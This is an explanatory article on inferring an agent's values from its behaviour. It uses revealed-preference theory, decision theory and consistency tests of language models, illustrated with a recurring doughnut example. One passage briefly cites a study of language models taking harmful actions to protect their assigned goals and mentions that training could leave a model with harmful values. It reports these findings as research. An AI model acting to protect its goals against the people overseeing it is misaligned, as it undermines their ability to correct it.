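# Inferring an Agent's Values from Its Behaviour and Internal Predictive Structure

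## What it means to infer an agent's values

Inferring an agent's values means working out from evidence what the agent cares about. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine, and the evidence includes both what it does and how its internal machinery predicts and controls its surroundings. Economists have long tried to infer preferences from choices, while psychologists, neuroscientists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have studied the same problem with other methods. All of them face the difficulty that one piece of behaviour usually fits several accounts of what the agent was trying to achieve.

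Take a woman called Ana, who sets out one lunchtime for a vegetarian café. On the way she passes a doughnut shop, goes in and eats a doughnut. At least five explanations fit:

1. She prefers doughnuts to anything the café serves, and the café was her plan only until she saw the shop.
2. She has come to believe, wrongly, that the café is closed today.
3. She would rather have eaten at the café, but she gave in to temptation.
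4. She has turned in at that door so often that she now does it from habit, without comparing one lunch with another.
5. Her brain predicted that she would eat a doughnut, and she acted so as to make the prediction true.

The predictive explanation is the least familiar. It comes from free-energy accounts of the brain, which treat an agent's goals as a kind of expectation. It can be compatible with the other explanations, since it may describe how a preference or a habit works.

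In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) showed subjects nearly the same walk as a path on a small map. The walker heads for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, then turns off and ends up at a doughnut store. Some subjects had already seen two earlier trips that suggested the walker liked the café, and they knew that the walker was correctly informed about the restaurants. They rated temptation the most plausible explanation. Another 31 people, who had neither piece of background, wrote explanations in their own words, and they gave false beliefs and simple preference more often than temptation. The two tasks differed in form, so the contrast is not clean, but it is consistent with the idea that an observer's interpretation of a walk depends heavily on what the observer already knows about the walker.

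### The basic terms

*Values*, in the broad sense, are whatever an agent cares about. Ana might care about her health, animals, pleasure and getting back to work on time. The nature of this caring is still disputed.

A *preference* is a narrower notion, a ranking of two options or outcomes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes being disposed to choose one option over another, liking it more, and judging it better all things considered. These can differ in the same person. At the shop door, Ana may be disposed to choose the doughnut, enjoy the café's soup just as much, and judge that, all things considered, she ought to walk on.

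A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. If Ana prefers the café lunch, 10 for the lunch and 6 for the doughnut will do, and so will 100 and 60. A *reward function* works at a finer grain. It assigns numbers to states and actions, and an observer then models the agent as maximising their total over time: so much for the taste of the doughnut, a little off for every block walked, something off again for a sluggish afternoon. The format has limits. Suppose Ana promised a friend to eat no sugar this month. Whether the doughnut breaks a promise depends on something that happened weeks ago, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that a reward function cannot easily express a concern of that kind unless the description of the present state already includes the relevant history. (Engineers also speak of a "value function", meaning the total reward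 an agent can expect from a given position onwards. *Expected return* is a less confusing name for it.)

A *belief* is how the agent takes the world to be, for instance that the café is open, or that it is probably open. A *policy* is the rule that gives the agent's action in each situation. Ana's policy covers the doughnut shop at lunchtime, and it also covers the same shop in the rain, or after a large breakfast, or on a street she will never visit. Finally, a *planner* is whatever turns a reward function into a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put all of a person's rationality, irrationality and bias into this one component. If *R* is the reward function, *p* the planner and *π* the policy, then

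*p*(*R*) = *π*.

Somebody who watched Ana in every possible situation would learn *π*. They would still have to infer the other two terms, her preferences and her planner, and different combinations of these can produce the same behaviour. Ana might go into the shop because she strongly likes doughnuts and plans competently, or because she likes the café more but her planning fails when she smells sugar.

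A *generative model* is an agent's internal probabilistic model of how hidden causes produce what it senses. When someone lifts a litre carton of milk that they believe is full, the hidden cause is the amount of milk and the sensation is the weight in their hand. Their model predicts a weight of about a kilogram, and their arm tenses to match. If the carton is nearly empty, their hand flies up. The difference between the predicted weight and the felt weight is a *prediction error*. People usually remove such an error by changing their belief about how much milk there is, but they could also buy more milk so that the carton weighs what the model predicted. On the prediction account of Ana's lunch, eating the doughnut resembles buying the milk, because it makes what she senses match what her model predicted.

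### Three questions in one

"What does Ana value?" combines three separate questions: what her values consist in, what counts as evidence of them, and why anyone wants to know. Suppose a neuroscientist records Ana's brain as she passes the doughnut shop and finds a powerful response to the smell of frying. Someone who thinks that values are the internal states that drive behaviour will say that the recording shows one of Ana's values. Someone who thinks that her values are what she would stand by after reflection will treat the same recording as evidence of a craving, which leaves open whether she values doughnuts. Their disagreement is about what values are, since both accept the data. A delivery firm that wants to forecast her lunches can use the recording without resolving that disagreement.

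Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described "values", while 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. They gathered the papers by following citations from four well-known works on training AI systems with human feedback. Most such feedback consists of comparisons between two answers, so a heavy focus on preferences is to be expected in this sample. Their annotators also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value. Even with a generous allowance for both limitations, leaving "values" undefined seems to be the norm in this literature.

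The definitions that do appear differ. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) equates values with "systematic preferences" and holds that most of them are implicit, so that people rely on them without being aware of it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead treat health, beauty and humour as evaluative concepts from which people construct their preferences case by case. A ranking of café over doughnut leaves out the reason for it, which matters once the options change. If Ana ranks the café first because of her health, she will probably want the salad when she eats somewhere new. If she ranks it first out of concern for animals, she might be happy with a vegan doughnut. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) also places values and preferences at different levels of a hierarchy, and objects that training on human feedback treats a deep moral commitment and a passing taste the same way.

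The question of what values are is easily confused with the question of what counts as evidence for them, partly because an answer to the first tends to settle the second. If a preference is just a disposition to choose, then choices are the best possible evidence of it. But researchers also reason in the other direction. Choices are easy to record, so researchers collect them and end up speaking as if there were nothing else to find.

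### Predicting Ana and serving her

What the answer is for makes a practical difference, and two accounts of Ana will show it. Both of them reproduce her walk exactly.

On the temptation account, the café lunch is worth 10 to Ana and the doughnut 6, but she discounts anything she has to wait for. Evans and colleagues model this by dividing an outcome's worth by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* measures impatience. If *k* is 1, the shop is three steps from Ana's home and the café is four, then at home the doughnut has a discounted value of 6/4 = 1.5 and the lunch 10/5 = 2, so she sets out for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut is immediate and has its full value of 6, while the lunch is still one step away and has a discounted value of 10/2 = 5, so she goes into the shop.

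On the preference account the numbers are reversed, so the doughnut is worth 10 to Ana and the café 6, and waiting makes no difference. Her only limitation is that she compares only the options that come to mind. At home she thinks of the café, so she sets out for it. Then she sees the doughnuts and chooses one because she likes it better.

Both accounts predict that Ana will have a doughnut today, and another tomorrow if nothing changes. A forecaster can therefore use either account, but someone who wants to help Ana needs to know which is right. If it is the temptation account, a good friend would suggest a different street or order the café lunch in advance. If it is the preference account, the friend would mention the doughnut shop before she leaves home, so that she doesn't have to change her plans on the way. Either kind of help would work against her if the other account were right.

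More evidence might separate the two accounts. Suppose someone mentions the shop to Ana while she is still at home. The temptation account predicts that she will stick with the café, which scores 2 against 1.5 for the doughnut, while the preference account predicts that she will ask for a doughnut. But a defender of the preference account can reply that Ana gives the healthy answer whenever someone asks, and then both accounts predict the same answer. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that such an adjustment is always available for an agent that makes mistakes of an unknown kind, so behaviour alone cannot single out its reward function.

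*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a short follow-up to their paper, compares the problem with a physical theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around in perfect agreement with general relativity. No experiment could distinguish this theory from Einstein's, and either would work for prediction. The choice between "prediction-identical" sets of preferences still matters, because an AI system that maximises one set may act very differently than it would if it maximised another. A reader's comment on the post gives two examples. A man who drinks coffee every morning may want it, or he may want to be free of it but be unable to wake up otherwise. Someone who has never touched heroin would behave as if they wanted it once they had tried it, so their abstinence could be interpreted as a mistake.

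The danger exists even when the theories are not perfectly matched. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that infers that the person enjoys boring tasks predicts the daily behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A system that identifies the goal but gets some details of the plan wrong could easily score lower, and ranking the two by accuracy would then favour the one that is badly wrong about what the person wants. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) simulates a case even closer to Ana's, in which agents with two decision systems move around a grid that contains a doughnut and some kale. Agents that start near the doughnut eat it. An inference method that assumes the agents are rational can explain this only by assigning the doughnut a positive reward,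 and a designer who relied on that result would be wrong about whether the agents would prefer a doughnut or nothing.

Predicting everything Ana would do and say in any circumstances, including her considered answers about her own life, may not reveal what she values. Christiano thinks it would still be unclear how to extract a reasonable account of what a human wants, even with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the human would do after any sequence of observations. Ana's table would include her reflective answers, her cravings and her slips, without marking which entries should count. A perfectly accurate model of her yields a perfect mimic, which would also buy the doughnut. To do better on her behalf, a helper needs a view about which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. Christiano calls this view "the main affair", although most technical work treats it as an afterthought.

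### Why alignment researchers ask

AI alignment is the project of making AI systems reliably act according to the values of one or more people. Alignment researchers have two reasons to care about value inference, and each calls for inferring the values of different agents.

One concerns the people a machine is meant to serve. A system that acts for someone over hours or days keeps facing choices that its instructions don't cover. When OpenAI revised its published guidance for its models in October 2026, it wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human intentions and values in order to judge well in such cases. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) goes into more detail about what there is to understand. It asks Anthropic's model Claude to attend to a user's immediate desires, the final goals behind them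 and standards the user might never think to state, along with the user's autonomy and long-term wellbeing. It also warns that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interest to their long-term detriment. Ana's immediate desire and her long-term interest may well call for different lunches, and respecting her autonomy may mean leaving the choice to her.

The other reason is that people may need to infer the machine's own values. Askell and colleagues accept that imperfect training could give a version of Claude harmful values, and that people must be able to identify them. The observer then faces the same problem with the AI system as with Ana. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) defines the values of a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) as a "latent and stable preference structure" that shows in its judgements across many contexts, and that researchers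 typically infer from behaviour. The survey of earlier studies in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) finds that language models do show structured priorities when values conflict, but that these priorities shift with the method of asking, for example between multiple-choice questions and open-ended replies.

Beliefs raise the same problem. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infer a single hidden quantity from a model's outputs, interpret it as a degree of belief, and check whether it predicts how the model will respond to new prompts. For highly capable models, it predicts responses well enough that they consider the description useful. This is a good test for forecasting, but a hidden quantity could pass it even if nothing inside the model resembles what Ana has when she believes that the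 café is closed.

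## Preferences revealed by choices

Economists have the oldest fully worked-out method for inferring people's preferences from their behaviour. They reason that if Ana could have had the soup but took the doughnut, she presumably did not prefer the soup. A *revealed preference* is a preference that an observer attributes to an agent because of what it chose when something else was available. A single choice is weak evidence, since almost any explanation fits it. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson saw that a series of choices is more informative, because the inferences from different choices can contradict each other. An observer can therefore use purchases alone to check whether an agent could have been following one ranking throughout.

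### Budgets and forbidden cycles

Suppose Ana buys only soup and doughnuts, and let (4,1) stand for four bowls of soup and one doughnut. On Monday a bowl of soup costs 2 euros and a doughnut costs 1, and she buys (4,1). On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys (1,4).

| | Cost of (4,1) | Cost of (1,4) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, prices (2,1) | 9, bought | 6 |
| Tuesday, prices (1,2) | 6 | 9, bought |

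On Monday a shopper paid 9 for the bundle (4,1) when (1,4) cost 6, revealing a preference for (4,1). On Tuesday she paid 9 for (1,4) when (4,1) cost 6, revealing the opposite preference. No fixed ranking on which more is better could have produced both purchases.

Let *q*ₜ be the prices on occasion *t*, *x*ₜ the bundle the agent bought, and *q*ₜ·*x* the cost of any bundle *x* at those prices. *x*ₜ is *directly revealed preferred* to *x*ₛ if *q*ₜ·*x*ₛ ≤ *q*ₜ·*x*ₜ, meaning the agent could have afforded *x*ₛ when it bought *x*ₜ. If *x*ₛ would have cost strictly less, the preference is strict, because the agent could have bought *x*ₛ and something extra with the money left over. One bundle is *revealed preferred* to another if a chain of direct revealed preferences leads from the first to the second.

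Ana's choices violate Samuelson's weak axiom, which forbids two different bundles from being directly revealed preferred to each other. With three or more goods, an agent can satisfy the weak axiom and still choose in a cycle, taking A over B, B over C and C over A. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker therefore extended the rule to cycles of any length, and economists call this the strong axiom. The version in use today, the *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP), forbids a cycle only if at least one preference in it is strict, so an agent who is indifferent between two bundles may buy one now and the other later.

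Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this is all that utility maximisation requires of such data. A finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function exists on which every purchase was at least as good as anything else the agent could have afforded. (Concave means, roughly, that mixtures are at least as good as extremes and that extra amounts add less and less.) The proof turns on a set of inequalities. For each purchase, look for a number *u*ₜ, the utility of the bundle, and a positive number *λ*ₜ, the worth of an extra euro on that occasion, such that for every pair of purchases

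*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + *λ*ₜ(*q*ₜ·*x*ₛ − *q*ₜ·*x*ₜ).

For Ana's two days this gives *u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ − 3*λ*₁ and *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ − 3*λ*₂. Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≤ −3(*λ*₁ + *λ*₂), which is impossible when both *λ*s are positive. When the numbers do exist, they define a utility function in which the utility of any bundle *x* is the smallest of the values *u*ₜ + *λ*ₜ(*q*ₜ·*x* − *q*ₜ·*x*ₜ) over all occasions *t*.

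The theorem needs the assumption that the agent can always be made a little better off. Without it, every set of purchases would be consistent with maximizing utility, because an agent who is indifferent between all bundles could buy any of them. Purchase data can never count against concavity, however, because if any utility function that meets this assumption fits the purchases, a concave one does too, as Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*.

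### How large is the inconsistency?

Hardly anyone satisfies GARP over a long series of purchases, so economists measure how badly an agent violates it, usually with Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index*. The index is the largest fraction *e* at which the forbidden cycles disappear when a bundle counts as affordable only if it cost no more than *e* times what the agent spent.

On both days, the bundle Ana passed over cost 6/9, or 2/3, of what she paid. If *e* is above 2/3, both comparisons still hold strictly, so the cycle remains. At exactly 2/3, they hold only as ties, and GARP permits a cycle of ties. Her index is therefore 2/3, compared with 1 for a perfectly consistent shopper.

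Polisson and Quah (2024) explain what this number measures in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*. Whatever well-behaved utility function we attribute to Ana, she could have reached the same utility for about a third less money on at least one of the days. Under at least one such function, she never overspent by more than that. An example is the smaller of 2*s* + *d* and *s* + 2*d*, where *s* is bowls of soup and *d* is doughnuts. It gives both of her bundles a utility of 6, so on Monday she paid 9 euros for a utility she could have had for 6 euros.

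Applied papers often shorten this to "the consumer wasted a third of her income". Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste implies a goal she could have reached more cheaply, and it is unclear what that goal was because no utility function fits her choices. He also objects to using the index to rank people. In his example, two shoppers have the same two conflicting sets of tastes. One follows the first set in nine periods out of ten, while the other switches every period. Most people would call the first shopper more consistent, but at the prices Echenique picks, both score 0.8. He recommends Polisson and Quah's more careful wording, but it does not solve the ranking problem. A score well below 1 establishes that no single utility function fits an agent's choices, but small differences between two agents' scores may mean very little.

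### People and language models on the same task

Outside a laboratory, a violation may only reflect a change in circumstances. Ana might have had guests on Tuesday who love doughnuts. Experimenters remove most such causes by having people make many budget choices in one sitting. Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, did this with 1,182 adults from a Dutch household panel. Each participant made 25 choices, dividing a budget between two accounts whose prices varied from round to round, knowing that only one account, picked with equal chances, would pay out. The average index was 0.881. Younger, richer and better-educated participants scored higher, and a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19% more household wealth. That association remained after the researchers controlled for many other differences between households, so the score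 is unlikely to be just noise. It could still reflect attention or ease with numbers more than stable preferences.

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the same kind of task to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. In each series, the model divided 100 points between two goods 25 times. It completed 100 series for each of four kinds of choice: risky assets, money now or in a month, money for itself or another person, and meat or tomatoes. The researchers also recruited 347 Americans, some for this standard version and some for two variations. One variation showed prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units". The other replaced the free division of points with a list of eleven options.

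| Average index | Risk | Time | Other people | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, standard version | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5, standard version | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT-3.5, prices turned round | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5, eleven options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

A high score on these budgets was informative, since 99.9% of simulated agents that chose at random violated GARP. But the model's consistency dropped sharply when the prices were stated the other way round, even though this didn't change what it could afford. People also became less consistent under the variations, but by less.

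A near-perfect score is also easier to get than it looks. An agent that always splits its points evenly, without comparing anything, scores exactly 1, because an even split maximises a simple utility function (the product of the two quantities) at any prices. GPT-3.5 did more than this, but the index alone could not have revealed the difference. The utility functions that Chen and colleagues fitted to its choices imply that it moved points towards whichever good was cheaper.

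Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk and social tasks with four later models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 averaged at least 0.994 on both, and presenting the options as a list no longer changed their scores significantly. Two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored between 0.953 and 0.994 at baseline and did worse with a list. Their scores fell further when a single prompt contained all 25 choices: Qwen fell from 0.980 to 0.739 on risk, and Llama from 0.968 to 0.756 on the social task. So within two years, the larger models no longer showed one of GPT-3.5's weaknesses on this narrow kind of problem.

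Models look less consistent in other kinds of choice. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) applied a revealed-preference test to moral dilemmas, and only seven of the 39 models were more consistent than 95% of randomly generated sets of answers. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. The models' rankings had almost no cycles, and the models always favoured plain improvements. But when the researchers added a third investment clearly worse than one already on offer, the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other shifted, in some models by a great deal.

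The newest test, from December 2026, uses menus of products in place of budgets. In *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026) asked GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash to pick from menus drawn from 18 Apple Watches. They put each of 8,807 menus to each model 2,000 times, with the items in random order. Because the models' answers vary, they tested whether each model's choices could come from drawing a ranking at random from a fixed probability distribution and taking the top-ranked watch on the menu. This requirement is much weaker than having one fixed ranking, but it still implies that adding a watch to a menu can never make a watch already there more likely to be chosen. Both models failed the test, GPT-6 Luna by the wider margin. The failure means that no mixture of rankings reproduces the choices exactly. It does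 not mean that the choices were chaotic, because with over 17 million answers from each model, even a slight departure would show up.

### What the menu tells the chooser

Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that an agent's choice between two options can sensibly depend on what else is on the menu. A dinner guest is offered a fruit basket with one apple left. She would like it but takes nothing, because taking the last one would be rude. Had there been two apples, she would have taken one. So she picks nothing from the menu {nothing, apple} and an apple from {nothing, apple, another apple}. Her preference between nothing and an apple appears to reverse because of an extra option she did not choose.

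In another of Sen's cases, a man accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea. If the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine, the man would have gone home. His taste for tea would be the same, but he would have learned something about his host from the offer of cocaine.

Both cases show that the same outward act can reflect different preferences. A guest who takes nothing from the basket may be polite or may dislike apples. The natural solution is to describe the options in more detail, so that "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple when there are others" count as different options. The guest's choices then no longer conflict.

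This repair can remove any violation, however. If Monday's doughnut and Tuesday's doughnut count as different goods, Ana's forbidden cycle vanishes as well. With fine enough descriptions, no agent ever chooses from the same options twice, and no set of choices can violate GARP. The observer therefore has to decide which differences between options matter, and cannot do so from the purchases alone. In Sen's dinner case, most of us decide without noticing because we know about manners. Nobody has such background knowledge about the language models whose odds shifted when a worse investment was added to the menu, so it is much harder to tell whether the extra option gave them information or just disrupted their calculation.

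### Acting as if

Afriat's result is a *representation theorem*, a proof that behaviour obeys certain axioms if and only if some objective exists that the behaviour maximises. An agent that passes the test therefore chooses *as if* it were maximising some function, but neither that function nor anything resembling it has to exist inside the agent. For example, the even-splitting agent from the budget task follows a one-line rule, yet its choices maximise a utility function.

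The function is also not unique. Suppose Ana swaps her purchases, buying (1,4) on Monday and (4,1) on Tuesday. Each bundle now costs 6, and the other would have cost 9, which was over her budget, so her choices contain no cycle. They fit a utility of √*s* + √*d*, but they also fit the function from before, the smaller of 2*s* + *d* and *s* + 2*d*. The two functions disagree if she is offered either seven bowls of soup and no doughnuts, or two of each. The mixed bundle has the higher utility on the first function, by about 2.83 to 2.65, and the soup has the higher utility on the second, by 7 to 6. More purchases would narrow the range of functions that fit, but a finite set always leaves more than one. As Andrews stresses, consistency also places no limit on what the objective is, so an agent with terrible goals can pass every test.

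Economists and philosophers have disagreed for decades about what, if anything, a preference is beyond a pattern in choices. The best-known defence of the view that it is nothing more is Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They argue that an economic model is about choices, and that a utility function is a compact way of describing them. Because the model makes no claim about what happens in the brain, a brain scan can neither support nor refute it. An advantage of this view is that two economists who disagree about psychology can still agree on what a consumer will buy when the price of soup doubles.

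Behaviourism, as Dietrich and List (2016) describe it in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, holds that preferences and beliefs are only redescriptions of what people do. They defend mentalism, the view that preferences are states that produce behaviour and are as real as the electrons and fields that physicists infer from their instruments. Behaviourists tend to conflate the claim that choices are the best evidence of a preference with the claim that the preference consists of those choices. The first claim may be true without the second, just as a track in a detector is the best evidence of a particle but is not the particle itself. Mentalism also gives an observer a reason to expect that a preference inferred from one set of choices will hold in a new situation, because the same state will still be producing the behaviour.

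Behaviourists have a good answer to part of this. Many mentalists are functionalists, who define a mental state by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* (2020) argues that a hypothesis about such a state amounts to a hypothesis about what the agent would do given various inputs, which a behaviourist can accept. A functionalist might reply that the role includes effects on other inner states, and that two agents with identical dispositions could differ there. That reply has force only if the inner differences matter for some purpose. They may be all that matters to a friend who wants to know whether Ana's doughnut was a lapse, though a shopkeeper forecasting sales can ignore them.

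A second objection to behaviourism is that it stops preferences from explaining choices. If Ana's preference for doughnuts just is the pattern of her buying them, then "she bought it because she prefers doughnuts" appears to explain the pattern with the pattern itself, and it names no cause. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this objection assumes the wrong idea of explanation. On the unificationist view, to explain is to bring many facts under few patterns, and a single preference ranking that covers thousands of purchases does so. This seems right as a defence of revealed preference as science, but people who ask why Ana went into the shop usually have something else in mind.

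The most damaging objection, which Daniel Hausman has pressed hardest, is that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows what the chooser believed. Romeo takes poison because he believes that Juliet is dead. She is alive, so he chose death when life with her was available, but nobody infers that he preferred death to life with Juliet. If the objection is right, the revealed preference programme cannot rely on observable behaviour alone, as it set out to do.

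Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes part of this but argues that the observer needs the agent's beliefs only to state which options the agent was choosing between. Romeo believed he was choosing between death and life without Juliet, and his choice does reveal how he ranked those two. Preference can still be a pattern in choices, provided the options are described as the agent sees them. Similarly, if Ana thought the café was closed, the option she turned down was a walk to a closed café, and her choice of the doughnut reveals nothing about how she ranks the café's lunch.

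In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2023) still holds that revealed preference theory is "completely untenable". For him, a preference is an agent's overall comparison of two alternatives in light of everything it cares about. People make such comparisons even when they have no choice between the alternatives. For example, Ana would rather it stayed dry on her way to lunch, but she can't choose the weather. Thoma's defender can appeal to what Ana would choose if she could, but the evidence then consists of choices that no one observes.

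Even if Thoma is right about what preferences are, her concession means that to infer Ana's preference from her walk, an observer must know which options Ana thought she had. A wrong guess about those options yields the wrong preference. The observer can't see Ana's belief about the café or her ranking of lunches, and has to infer both from the same walk past the doughnut shop.

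## Telling beliefs and desires apart from behaviour

Even if Ana is perfectly rational, her walk does not reveal what she wants. A perfectly rational agent always takes the option with the highest *expected utility*, which is the average utility of its possible results, weighted by how probable the agent thinks they are. Suppose lunch at the café is worth 10 to Ana, a walk to a locked door is worth 0, and a doughnut is worth *u*. If she thinks the café is open with probability *p*, walking on has an expected utility of 10*p*, so she goes into the doughnut shop when *u* is greater than 10*p*. Her walk therefore gives the observer one inequality with two unknowns, *u* and *p*. A mild liking for doughnuts (*u* = 3) is enough to send her into the shop if she thinks the café is probably closed (*p* = 0.2), and a strong liking (*u* = 11) is enough even if she is certain that the café is open.

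One way to tell Ana's beliefs from her desires is to watch more of her choices, especially between bets. If she would rather win a prize when the café is open than win it when a fair coin lands heads, she presumably thinks the café is more likely than not to be open. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage built much of modern decision theory on this idea. Anyone whose choices satisfy Savage's axioms acts as if maximising expected utility with a unique set of probabilities, but the uniqueness depends on an assumption about utility that no bet can test.

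### What bets leave open

Ana is offered two bets on the weather. One gives her some prize if it rains and a different prize if it stays dry, and the other swaps the prizes. Whatever the prizes are, she doesn't mind which bet she gets. By Savage's method, she gives rain a probability of 1/2. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows that a different probability fits her choices equally well if the value she places on prizes depends on the weather. For example, she might give rain a probability of only 1/3, but value every prize at 1.5 times its usual amount when it rains and 0.75 times when it is dry. Since 1/3 × 1.5 and 2/3 × 0.75 both equal 1/2, every bet has the same expected utility as before.

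The trick is general. For each state of the world *s*, let *p*(*s*) be the probability in the original account and *q*(*s*) the probability in any other account that rules nothing out. Then

*p*(*s*) · *u*(*x*) = *q*(*s*) · (*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)) · *u*(*x*),

so an observer can replace *p* with *q* and make up for it by multiplying the utility of everything in state *s* by *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*). Savage's axioms exclude some kinds of *state-dependent utility*. Ana can't, for instance, prefer an umbrella to an ice cream only when it rains. But they do not exclude a change of scale from one state to the next, and that is enough to leave her probabilities completely open.

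A case that Baccelli takes from Schervish and colleagues makes it harder to dismiss the rescaled account as perverse and assume that a prize is worth the same in every state. In this case, a dollar will be worth one euro if the government wins an election and two euros if it loses. Ana is indifferent between winning a euro if the government wins and winning a euro if it loses. She will then also be indifferent between two dollars if it wins and one dollar if it loses. An observer who assumes that a euro matters equally to her in both outcomes infers that she thinks them equally likely. An observer who assumes the same about a dollar infers that she thinks the government twice as likely to lose as to win. Her choices fit both inferences and give no reason to favour one currency over the other.

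Economists have looked for extra data to settle the matter. One proposal, which goes back to Jacques Drèze, uses people who can influence the events they bet on. If Ana works harder to bring about whichever event pays her more, her probabilities change from bet to bet, and one fixed set of multipliers generally cannot reproduce them all. Baccelli proves that, given enough variation of this kind, only one set of beliefs fits. The proof assumes that the effort itself does not make her worse off and that the multipliers do not change from bet to bet. It also covers some agents who cannot influence events but depart from expected utility, such as those who judge each bet by the most pessimistic of several probability estimates. The problem remains for an expected-utility maximiser who only watches events unfold, even though the standard theory treats such an agent as ideally rational.

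### Trading probability against utility

Savage's framework also requires the agent to have preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states, including ones that are hard to imagine, such as a gamble in which a coin toss decides tomorrow's weather. It also needs outcomes whose value does not depend on any further belief. Savage's example was a refreshing swim with friends. But Broome (1990) points out in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* that how much someone wants a swim depends on how likely they think they are to get cramp, and how bad cramp would be depends on how likely they would then be to drown.

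The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory that avoids both impossible gambles and pure outcomes by having an agent rank propositions, such as "it stays dry" or "I walk to the café and it is closed". The utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each is if the proposition is true. Every proposition except the impossible one splits into more detailed ones, so utility depends on belief at every level of detail.

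This theory also allows a new kind of freedom. Suppose that probabilities *P* and utilities *U* fit all of an agent's preferences. Then so do

*P*′ = *P*(*cU* + *d*) and *U*′ = (*aU* + *b*)/(*cU* + *d*),

provided that the constants meet three conditions:

- *ad* − *bc* is positive, which keeps the ranking from turning upside down.
- *cU* + *d* is positive for every proposition, so no probability becomes zero or negative.
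- *cU* + *d* equals 1 for the proposition that is certain to be true, so the probabilities still add up to 1.

Bolker proved that these are also the only alternatives. The formula works because *P*′ and *P*′*U*′ are both linear combinations of *P* and *PU*, which add when two mutually exclusive propositions are joined by "or". The new utility of the combined proposition is therefore the average of the two propositions' new utilities, weighted by their new probabilities.

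For example, Ana would rather it stayed dry on her way to lunch. One account gives dry weather and rain a probability of 0.5 each, with utilities of 1 and −1. With *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 0.5 and *d* = 1, the probability of dry weather becomes 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and its utility 1/1.5 = 2/3. The probability of rain becomes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and its utility −1/0.5 = −2. In the new account, Ana is more confident of dry weather and much more averse to rain. The two accounts still agree on all her preferences, as long as no more detailed proposition has a utility of −2 or lower in the first account.

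The change has a strange effect on choices. Abram's *probability is real and value is complex* describes an agent that can take either of two paths but does not know which of two worlds it is in. The table replaces the paths with Ana's lunch. The "before" columns use the post's numbers, and the "after" columns apply the four constants used for the weather.

| | Probability before | Utility before | Probability after | Utility after |
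|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café closed, she eats a doughnut | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| Café closed, she walks to it | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |
| Café open, she walks to it | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.4 |
| Café open, she eats a doughnut | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.1875 | −0.67 |

Before the change, eating a doughnut has a utility of 0.25 and walking on has a utility of −0.25. Afterwards the utilities are about 0.22 and −0.29, so she still eats the doughnut. But her beliefs now look odd, because her choice of lunch has become evidence about whether the café is closed. The probability that it is closed used to be the same whatever she chose, but is now 2/3 if she eats a doughnut and 2/7 if she walks on.

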